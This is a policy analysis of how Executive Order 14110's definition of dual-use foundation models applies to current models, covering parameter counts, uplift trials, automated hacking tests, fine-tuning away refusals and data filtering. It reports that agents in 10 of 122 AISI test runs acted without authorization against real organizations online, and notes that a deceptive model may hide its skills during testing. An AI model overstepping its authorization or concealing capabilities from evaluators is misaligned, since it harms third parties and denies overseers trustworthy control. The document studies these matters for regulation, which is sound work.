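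The evidence that small models can match large ones is much weaker in biology than in cyber. Wizwand's *Biological Reasoning on BioAlchemy*, a page of benchmark results, compares BioAlchemist-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller model scored higher on GPQA-Bio, a set of hard biology questions (62.11% against 55.79%), but lower on ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures (46.2% against 52.78%). Its average over five tests was slightly higher, at 42.82% against 41.35%. ProtocolQA is probably more relevant to weapons, because someone trying to make a pathogen has to get procedures to work. GPT-OSS-20B is also only two and a half times as big as BioAlchemist-8B, so the comparison is weak evidence about how small models perform against much larger ones.

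### Total and active parameters

The parameter count is ambiguous for many current models because they use only part of the network to process each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, the "experts", and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The model therefore has a total parameter count and a much smaller active count, which is the number used for any one token.

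Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, so the model uses about 4% of its parameters for each token. The newer *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has the same total.

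*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active. DeepSeek R1, an influential Chinese model from January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports. Kolibri-1, a smaller open model that Mayoral-Vilches also tested, has 78 billion parameters, with 3.5 billion active.

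| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Meets the floor by total? | Meets the floor by active count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Yes | Yes |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Kolibri-1 | 78 billion | 3.5 billion | Yes | No |

The three largest models have enough total and active parameters to meet a floor of either 10 billion or 20 billion. Whether Kolibri-1 meets the floor depends on which count is used. A model with K2-Horizon's total but slightly fewer active parameters would fall below 20 billion by the active count.

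The order's wording favors the total, because the definition covers a model that "contains" at least tens of billions of parameters, and a model contains its idle experts. Different tokens also use different experts, so a long answer can use far more parameters than the active count includes. Li's results support the same choice for factual knowledge. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total accounted for 67% of the variation in scores on the factual questions, compared with 41% for the active count. The best argument for the active count is that it tracks the computing done on each token, but section 3(k) does not mention that.

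Using the total parameter count includes some weak models. Kolibri-1 solved only 5.3% of the Cybench tasks, a quarter as many as the distilled model with 4 billion parameters, though Mayoral-Vilches attributes some of that gap to the testing software's problems parsing its answers. Compressed models can be weak too. Bonsai 2 has 27 billion parameters, stored so compactly that it needs less memory than the 4-billion-parameter model, and it solved 8.2% of the tasks. Both Kolibri-1 and Bonsai 2 meet the order's minimum size, but the 4-billion-parameter model does not, even though it solved more tasks than either.

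### Whether the floor was worth having

The main argument for a minimum parameter count is that developers choose the count before training and others can verify it. A company can therefore make sure a model falls outside this element of the definition, which it can't do with "broad data" or "serious risk". A threshold of "at least 20 billion parameters in total" would have made this element about as clear as a legal definition can be.

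It would also have been enforceable, provided that companies had to disclose the number. A regulator can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but the big closed developers keep their counts secret, and outside estimates are rough. Mayoral-Vilches considers anything from 1 to 6 trillion plausible for Claude's Opus models. Li's factual questions can also be used to estimate size, since a model that can recall more obscure facts must have more room to store them, but the estimate can easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. An estimate of 15 billion would mean anything from 5 to 45 billion, which is too wide a range to decide a case near the floor.

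A parameter floor also spares small developers the work of finding out whether their models are dangerous, but a model's size is a poor guide to the size of its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends matching the type of threshold to its purpose, so a government that wants to protect startups could exempt firms with few employees or little revenue. A parameter floor exempts Cisco's 8-billion-parameter model, even though Cisco is a very large company, but does not exempt a startup's 30-billion-parameter model.

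The case against the floor is that parameter count is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions relying on such indirect measures tend to diverge from their purpose, and notes that training compute tracks performance more closely than parameter count does. It adds that a partly redundant second measure can still be a useful backup. That is true if meeting either measure is enough, because the second can then catch a model that the first missed. But section 3(k) requires a model to meet every element, so a model below the parameter floor is excluded even if it meets all the others.

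Gupta and colleagues go further and call model size a "red herring". Their main example is a model with 170 million parameters that beat one with 3 billion at picking out objects in images. Gupta and Reddie point to small models that Ukraine's military uses, with only millions of parameters. Both examples are weak objections to section 3(k), because such narrow systems, whatever their size, would fail the requirement for a wide range of contexts. Small language models that remain general-purpose after specialized training, such as Cisco's, are a stronger objection. If one of those became seriously dangerous, only the parameter minimum would exclude it from the definition.

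By July 2024, NTIA had recognized that the parameter threshold was a problem for biological models. It noted that biological design tools with more than 10 billion parameters were only just appearing, and said that sufficiently capable ones "of any scale" belonged in the same discussion as dual-use foundation models. The order's interim reporting test had no minimum parameter count, so a small model trained with enough compute could still trigger a report.

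Without the parameter floor in section 3(k), the developers of thousands of small models would have had to test for dangerous capabilities to be sure the definition didn't cover their models, though very few would have met the capability element. The floor avoided that testing, but it could also exclude a small model that had those capabilities. That risk was low in 2023 and has grown as small models have improved.

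## High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk

The capability element is the only part of section 3(k) about danger. It requires that a model show, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order doesn't define any of the key words.

### What the phrase requires

Under a literal reading of the definition, the serious risk has to come from the tasks, not the model. A tester would ask whether a task is dangerous, and then whether the model is good at it. A model that explains the chemistry of nerve agents only as well as a university textbook does would arguably meet this element even though it makes nobody less safe, because it performs well at a dangerous task.

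The main clause concerns how well a model performs, but the weapons example suggests a test based on what the model adds. The phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" implies a comparison with the barrier that existed before. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the element as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold, and notes that the order specifies the types of risk but not their severity.

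The order gives no scale for "high levels" of performance. The phrase could mean as good as an expert, better than most other models, or good enough to do harm. The choice matters because models are improving so fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models were well above that trend. A great many current models qualify if "high" means high by the standards of October 2023. If it means near the top of the current field, a model stops qualifying when its rivals overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

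High performance could be defined by comparison with models from a particular year, as in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match the performance of such a model from 2024 on common benchmarks. But *Legal Considerations* puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the reference model was hypothetical. The final version of the bill dropped this comparison.

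The order also gives no test for "serious". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that other industries often use numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues also think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for numerical thresholds to decide cases, so the drafters may have had no better word available. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 repeated the order's examples without further defining a serious risk, according to *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a note by Egan, Simon and colleagues to clients of the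 law firm Skadden.

The open-ended phrase "such as by" makes this element unclear. A developer that rules out all three examples still can't be sure its model falls outside the element, because an official could later name a fourth danger. A court would probably expect that danger to resemble the other three, but the main clause also lists national economic security, and none of the examples deals specifically with the economy.

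### Weapons, and the question of a baseline

Judging whether a model substantially lowers the barrier to making a weapon requires knowing how high the barrier was without it. The comparison could be with a person who has a search engine, an earlier model, or access to an expert, and the order doesn't specify which.

Researchers answer this kind of question with a controlled uplift study. They randomly assign non-experts to two groups and give both groups the same task. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the model. Graders then score the work without knowing which group it came from, and the difference in scores between the groups is the uplift.

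*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial yet in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the methods. Half had access to the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

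The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. With only nine successes in total, that ratio is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

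Other measures looked better for the models. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. (Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.)

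It is unclear whether 1.4 times is "substantial," and the trial was too small to establish much. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so a regulator who considered a doubling substantial and relied on a similar trial would probably miss it.

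The effect is much larger when the work takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small effect. Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, and some of the questions were available online. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so an uplift study partly measures how well people use a model.

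The difference between these two results matters because the order covers a lower barrier to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" a weapon, and given the "or", a lower barrier to any one of these should be enough. Zhang's tasks are closest to designing and Hong's to synthesizing. A lawyer could therefore cite Zhang's study to argue that the models of mid-2025 belong in the category, or Hong's to argue that they don't. The text favors the first argument, although general biology problems are not weapon designs, and a design is much less dangerous when the people who have it can't carry it out.

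It is also unclear who counts as a non-expert. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a scholarly review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, since they ask better questions and can judge the answers. It also suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist with a doctorate may or may not count as a non-expert in virology under the order.

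A study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights came closest to quantifying "substantially". In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, on paper only, with either a search engine or an unreleased model. Some participants used the model from the start, and others used it to revise a plan they had written without it. The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. For example, if experts gave the unaided plans a 20% chance of succeeding at some stage, the plans written with the model would have to average at least 30%.

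Only the radiological plans met that test. Yet in all four fields, the experts often judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's, including in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. The main clause and the example therefore conflict for this model. It has a good claim to qualify in every field if the element depends on how well it performs, but in only one if the element depends on what it adds to a search engine. The model might meet the element either way, because the order's list of weapons is also joined by "or" and includes radiological weapons. However, the researchers chose the 10% figure themselves, and nobody tested whether any of the plans would work.

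The answer also changes when a new model is compared with an earlier one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. This comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, since anybody can already get Kimi K3, but it would be a very lenient legal test. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 20% over the one before, the chance would end up about two and a half times as high, even though no single model had lowered the barrier by much.

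A search engine is probably the most natural baseline for a text written in 2023, when few people had used anything else for such questions. Against that baseline, the first published trials gave little reason to think that existing models met the definition. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarizes an OpenAI study of 100 people that found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

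### Automated hacking

The cyber example covers models that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target. It doesn't mention non-experts or a barrier to entry, so a tester can check for this ability by having the model attack a system, without a control group.

In 2023, automated searches for software flaws mostly relied on fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A person then had to work out whether an attacker could exploit the crash. Language models could explain a flaw or draft a piece of attack code, but people had to join the steps together. NTIA wrote in 2024 that AI agents, which can take actions such as running code, still couldn't perform complex or open-ended tasks independently. The drafters were therefore mostly describing a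 capability they expected models to gain later.

Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) says that a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. The severity of those flaws is not public. In an earlier test on Firefox, a Claude Opus model found 22 flaws, 14 of them high-severity.

Governments now directly test whether models can exploit security flaws. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart, AISI, assessed Kimi K3 with a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI also has 95 narrower tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber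 evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for the Mythos preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

The strongest evidence comes from tests on whole networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that the Mythos preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder test networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2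 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, but that doesn't matter under section 3(k), because the definition disregards safeguards. Other features of the test are reasons to discount the result a little. No security team was watching the network, though real companies often have one, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also covered only one network, while the definition refers to "a wide range of potential targets". Still, a model that finds its own way into a network with no planted route probably has a skill that carries over to others.

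The two Astra models seem to meet the order's example on any sensible reading. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the hardest network, and GPT-5.5, which passed most of AISI's expert-level tasks, are much harder to classify. Both are good at hacking by the standards of 2023, but the term "powerful" sets no specific threshold for skill.

### Who evades human control

The third example, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight", leaves unclear whether the model or the person using it does the evading. "Permitting" suggests the user, for instance a trader who uses a model to hide forbidden deals from the compliance department. On that reading, any model that writes convincing prose might qualify, because people mostly evade oversight by telling plausible stories.

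The other reading has better support. "Frontier AI Regulation", the July 2023 paper whose phrase the order nearly repeats, describes evading human control as a capability of the model itself. NTIA read the order the same way in 2024, as referring to AI systems that escape control by deception, obfuscation or copying themselves. It called this risk "as-yet speculative" and said serious harm would require systems more capable than any then known, with more permissions and resources than people were giving them.

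On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. The institute found that in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge, using several models, an agent had acted without authorization against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, so they had the permissions that NTIA thought were missing in 2024.

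An agent that exceeds its instructions isn't necessarily evading oversight by deception, and AISI's staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident is also evidence about what models tend to do, whereas the capability element concerns how well they can do it. A model would meet the element if it deceived people very well when a tester asked it to, even if it never did so otherwise. One that constantly tried to evade its controls but always got caught would not meet it.

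A model that is very good at deception may be able to hide this skill during testing. A low score on a deception test would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks the skill, although a high score would show that it has it.

### Measuring capability or measuring inputs

*Legal Considerations* gives the main reason for a definition to mention capability despite these problems. A definition that names the capability directly doesn't become outdated as developers learn to do more with fewer resources. The order supports this, since its wording about hacking describes the most worrying models of 2026 quite well, while its parameter floor has become less reliable.

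The paper's two objections still apply. Measurements of capability are less objective than measurements of computing power, and they are usually impossible before training ends. A capability test therefore suits a rule about releasing models better than one about building them.

Gupta and Reddie argue that the order was concerned with effects but used an input as its trigger. That is true of the reporting duty, which used computing power, but less fair to section 3(k), whose definition includes effects. Gupta and Reddie would base rules on demonstrated capability, measured with live benchmarks. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power as a first filter and capability as the trigger for extra safety measures. This seems the better design, because it spares most developers expensive capability tests and doesn't treat a large training run as proof of danger.

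The best reply to the objection about measurement is that developers now make such judgments themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published frameworks that tie a model's release to such thresholds. To apply one, a company has to decide whether a model is good enough at something dangerous, which is the judgment that section 3(k) calls for. Anthropic's uplift trials, for example, contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules, according to Zhang and colleagues. After its radiological result, Amazon added safety training, updated its content filters and repeated the test before a broader release. It found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

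Companies routinely make this judgment, but it is still some way from objective. Each company sets its own threshold, chooses its own baseline and evaluates its own results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues note that the frameworks differ substantially in how they define and test their thresholds, and that an earlier review found no model report that met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. If Amazon had required an improvement of 20% of the scale, it might have reached a different conclusion about the same plans. A regulator would have to choose one method and require everyone to use it, and a company whose model barely exceeded the threshold would have a strong reason to challenge that choice in court.

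Companies also make these judgments after training, so the objection about timing mostly holds. It is weaker once a developer has a model that passes a test, because the developer can safely assume that a more powerful successor will pass too. The main uncertainty is therefore which model will be the first to pass.

### A verdict on each example

The weapons example was neither clear nor enforceable as written. A rule could have fixed this by specifying the baseline, the kind of non-expert and how much improvement counts. The Amazon study shows that this can be done, though a study with more than 500 participants is expensive. Leading models since mid-2025 probably meet the example if helping with the computer-based part of the work is enough. If a novice has to succeed in the laboratory, the evidence is inconclusive and comes from models now several generations old.

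The hacking example has held up best. A regulator with access to a model can test whether it can break into a practice network, and the most capable models now do. To judge less capable models, the example still needed a named test and a pass mark. The 2026 order on covered frontier models fills that gap with classified tests.

The example about human control was legally the weakest, although the danger it describes is far less speculative than it was in 2024. A developer couldn't tell from the text whose evasion counted or how skilled it had to be. Because there was no agreed test, an official who declared that a model met this example would have struggled to defend the decision in court.

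## Models that could be easily modified, and models with safeguards

Under two parts of section 3(k), the words "could be easily modified to exhibit" and the sentence on safeguards, whether a model meets the definition can depend on abilities that its users may never see.

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110 lists fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards as separate risks. Fine-tuning can give a model new abilities, while removing a safeguard exposes abilities it already has.

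### What counts as modifying a model

The order doesn't define "modified". Fine-tuning counts on any reading, because it changes the model's parameters.

It is harder to say whether the definition covers what a model can do only with tools. Section 3 defines an "AI model" as a component of an information system and defines an "AI system" separately, so giving a model a web browser arguably changes the system but not the model. Applied strictly, this reading would make the order's hacking example almost pointless, because a language model without tools can only produce text. A tester would probably have to give the model the usual tools and count whatever it then does as something it "exhibits".

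Using more computing power when running a model, such as by letting it work longer or try again, doesn't alter the model either, but it can change the result considerably. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 1 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 90% in 22. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of about $46 for a run of the same length with GLM-5.2, a weaker Chinese open-weight model, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence that the true rate is 10%, and a real company might notice the failed attempts. Still, a model's level of performance depends partly on how many attempts the tester pays for, and the order doesn't specify how many to use.

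### Easily for whom, and at what cost

The order doesn't say for whom the modification must be easy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers already consider different attackers. OpenAI's threshold for dangerous biological capability is about helping novices, while Anthropic, as Zhang notes, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

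Whether an open-weight model could be "easily modified" probably depends on the skill of the most capable person willing to share a modified version. The word "easily" seems to suit a novice better than an expert, but a novice who can't fine-tune a model can download one that somebody else has modified, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

Of the six attributes, money is the easiest to put a number on, and published studies support three rough levels.

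Someone who already has suitable data can do a short fine-tuning run for about $100. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, give the example of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers had kept certain biological knowledge out of its training data. Restoring that knowledge takes about 10 hours on one advanced chip, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. The model has fewer parameters than the order's definition requires. If the cost rises in proportion to size, the same run on a model with 100 billion parameters would cost about $700, though a larger model may also need more data.

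Someone who lacks the data also has to pay for it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced the 6.9-billion-parameter model, used an existing collection of biology papers as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 making that collection, related datasets and the accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues think a truly dangerous dataset might be much harder to put together.

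An attacker with a million dollars or more can afford long training runs designed by specialists. OpenAI assumed an attacker like this when it tested its open-weight model.

| Budget | What it pays for | Models it could add to the category |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | A short fine-tuning run on data that is already at hand | Models that have a dangerous ability but refuse to use it, and smaller models that lack knowledge available in public datasets |
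| $200,000 | Experts to assemble a specialized dataset, plus the fine-tuning | Models that lack knowledge nobody has yet collected in one place |
| $1 million or more | Long training runs with specialized data and tools | Models with strong general skills that fall somewhat short at a dangerous task |

The order does not say how much money or skill a modification can require and still count as easy. A $100 modification is clearly easy, but few people would say the same of a million-dollar project with specialist engineers, even though it costs much less than training a leading model from scratch. Without some limit, every model would qualify, because somebody with an unlimited budget could train even a blank network into a dangerous model.

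Whether a given model meets the definition can also change after its release. Chips get cheaper and researchers publish new datasets, which can make a model easier to modify, so an open-weight model could meet the definition years later even if its developer does nothing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) is the most thorough published attempt to measure this. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well above the order's parameter floor, the researchers acted as an attacker who had technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release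 any of these versions.

The biology version improved a lot. One of its tests had long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the experts' score of about 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four main tests and lower on the other three. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same.

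The hacking version hardly improved. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges, but its gain on professional-level ones was within the margin of error, and it failed every simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and training on hacking didn't fix them. Its success rate rose slowly with more attempts, and the researchers estimated it would need 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might suit someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer, but would probably deter anyone trying to attack a live system unnoticed.

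These results suggest that the largest budget in the table adds fewer models than one might expect, at least among models that already have a lot of general training. Most of the gain in biology came from training with a web browser and from ending refusals, which takes a smaller budget than the training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" capability in either field. Even so, gpt-oss-120b might have met section 3(k). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, which is close to the order's weapons example. But the main clause requires only high performance at dangerous tasks, and a model that outscores experts on questions about creating a biological threat arguably meets that requirement. The question didn't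 have to be decided because the order was no longer in force by then.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They also did not give the rival open models such training, so their comparison understates what those models could do.

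This kind of test has since become a standard recommendation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release, because releasing a model's weights in effect releases every version that other people could make from it. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. One successful modification proves that a model meets the order's clause, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A company could therefore test its model in good faith, conclude that the definition doesn't cover it, and later turn out to be wrong.

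### Why refusals and filters don't count

Developers mainly use two kinds of technical safeguard to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Refusal training changes the model's parameters so that it tends to decline such requests. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. Neither safeguard removes the underlying knowledge from the model. When gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the questions about biological threats, the score measured its willingness to answer, and a regulator who took it as a measure of ability would have badly underestimated the model.

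For the same reason, government testers switched off the safeguards of closed US models when they compared them with Kimi K3, according to NIST.

Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter. Refusal training comes with the weights, but AISI describes it as often easy to reverse, and Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without making the model less capable. The developer can't monitor users, ban them or recall the copies. NTIA notes that people can remove "superficial safeguards" from such models. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove, and Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the government tests.

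In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A dangerous skill that a company blocks with filters in its closed model may therefore be available in an open-weight model, without those filters, within a year.

Legally, though, the safeguards sentence makes more difference to closed models. If someone can strip an open-weight model's refusals for $100, the model "could be easily modified" and would meet the definition even without the sentence. Outsiders can't do that to a closed model because they don't have the weights, so without the sentence its developer could have argued that the product people use performs badly at dangerous tasks and that nobody else can easily change it.

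### Missing knowledge

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning something dangerous by removing the relevant material from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues distinguish this from limiting access to an ability the model has, and from trying to remove the ability after the main training.

The order's wording supports treating a model's lack of knowledge differently from a safeguard. The sentence on safeguards covers measures that try to keep users from exploiting "the relevant unsafe capabilities", which implies that the model has them. If a model lacks them, the only remaining question is whether someone could easily add them.

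It isn't always obvious whether a model lacks an ability or is only blocked from using it. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues helps to distinguish the two. They trained several versions of their model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some versions, they first removed documents flagged in a search for terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the total under the strictest filter. For comparison, they took a model trained on the full data and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

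Both methods worked at first. The researchers then trained the models further on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with biological threats. The model with circuit breaking quickly showed its dangerous knowledge again. It can't have learned this from that text, so it must have had the knowledge all along. The filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve. These models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the biology papers themselves, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. That is impressive by the standards of the field, but the run costs about $50.

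Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest filtered model on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the training compute. The effect grew with model size, so filtering might work even better on models large enough to meet the order's definition. The trend is only weak evidence of this, however, because their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far below the order's minimum.

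Light filtering of training data may have very little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss-120b, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction.

Filtering is easier to undo when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

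This helps in judging Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. Evo 2 is about 13 times as large as their biggest protein model, so if the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring the lost performance would take about $1,000. That estimate is rough because Evo 2 is a different kind of model, and better predictions about viral proteins are still far from an ability to cause harm. Even so, the missing data alone would be a weak argument for keeping Evo 2 out of the category, and its narrow range of uses is a better one.

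Filtered models can also use dangerous information they are given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. The order's hacking example suggests that testers should give a model tools. If those tools include a search engine, the model can recover some of the missing knowledge without any change to its weights. A person with the same search engine could also find the passage, so the model may not add much.

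With a newer training technique, whether a model lacks an ability or is only blocked from using it can depend on what the developer releases. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes training a model so that its knowledge of a subject such as virology is stored in a separate module. Without the module, the model performs much like one trained without data on that subject. If a company keeps the whole model on its own servers and switches the module off for most customers, the model still has the ability and the switch is a safeguard, so the definition still covers the model. If the company deletes the module and publishes the remaining weights, those weights are arguably a different model that lacks the ability. The experiments used models with up to 5 billion parameters.

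Filtering training data suits the order's weapons example much better than the other two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Deceiving an overseer is a behavior that requires hardly any rare facts. For hacking, attackers and defenders need much the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive skills without also limiting defensive ones.

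### Credit for making a model safer

The obvious objection to the safeguards sentence is that it gives developers no credit for adding safeguards. Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One spends months on refusal training, filters and monitoring, and the other releases its model without them. Both models meet the definition, so both companies have the same duties, and the first has one less reason to pay for safeguards.

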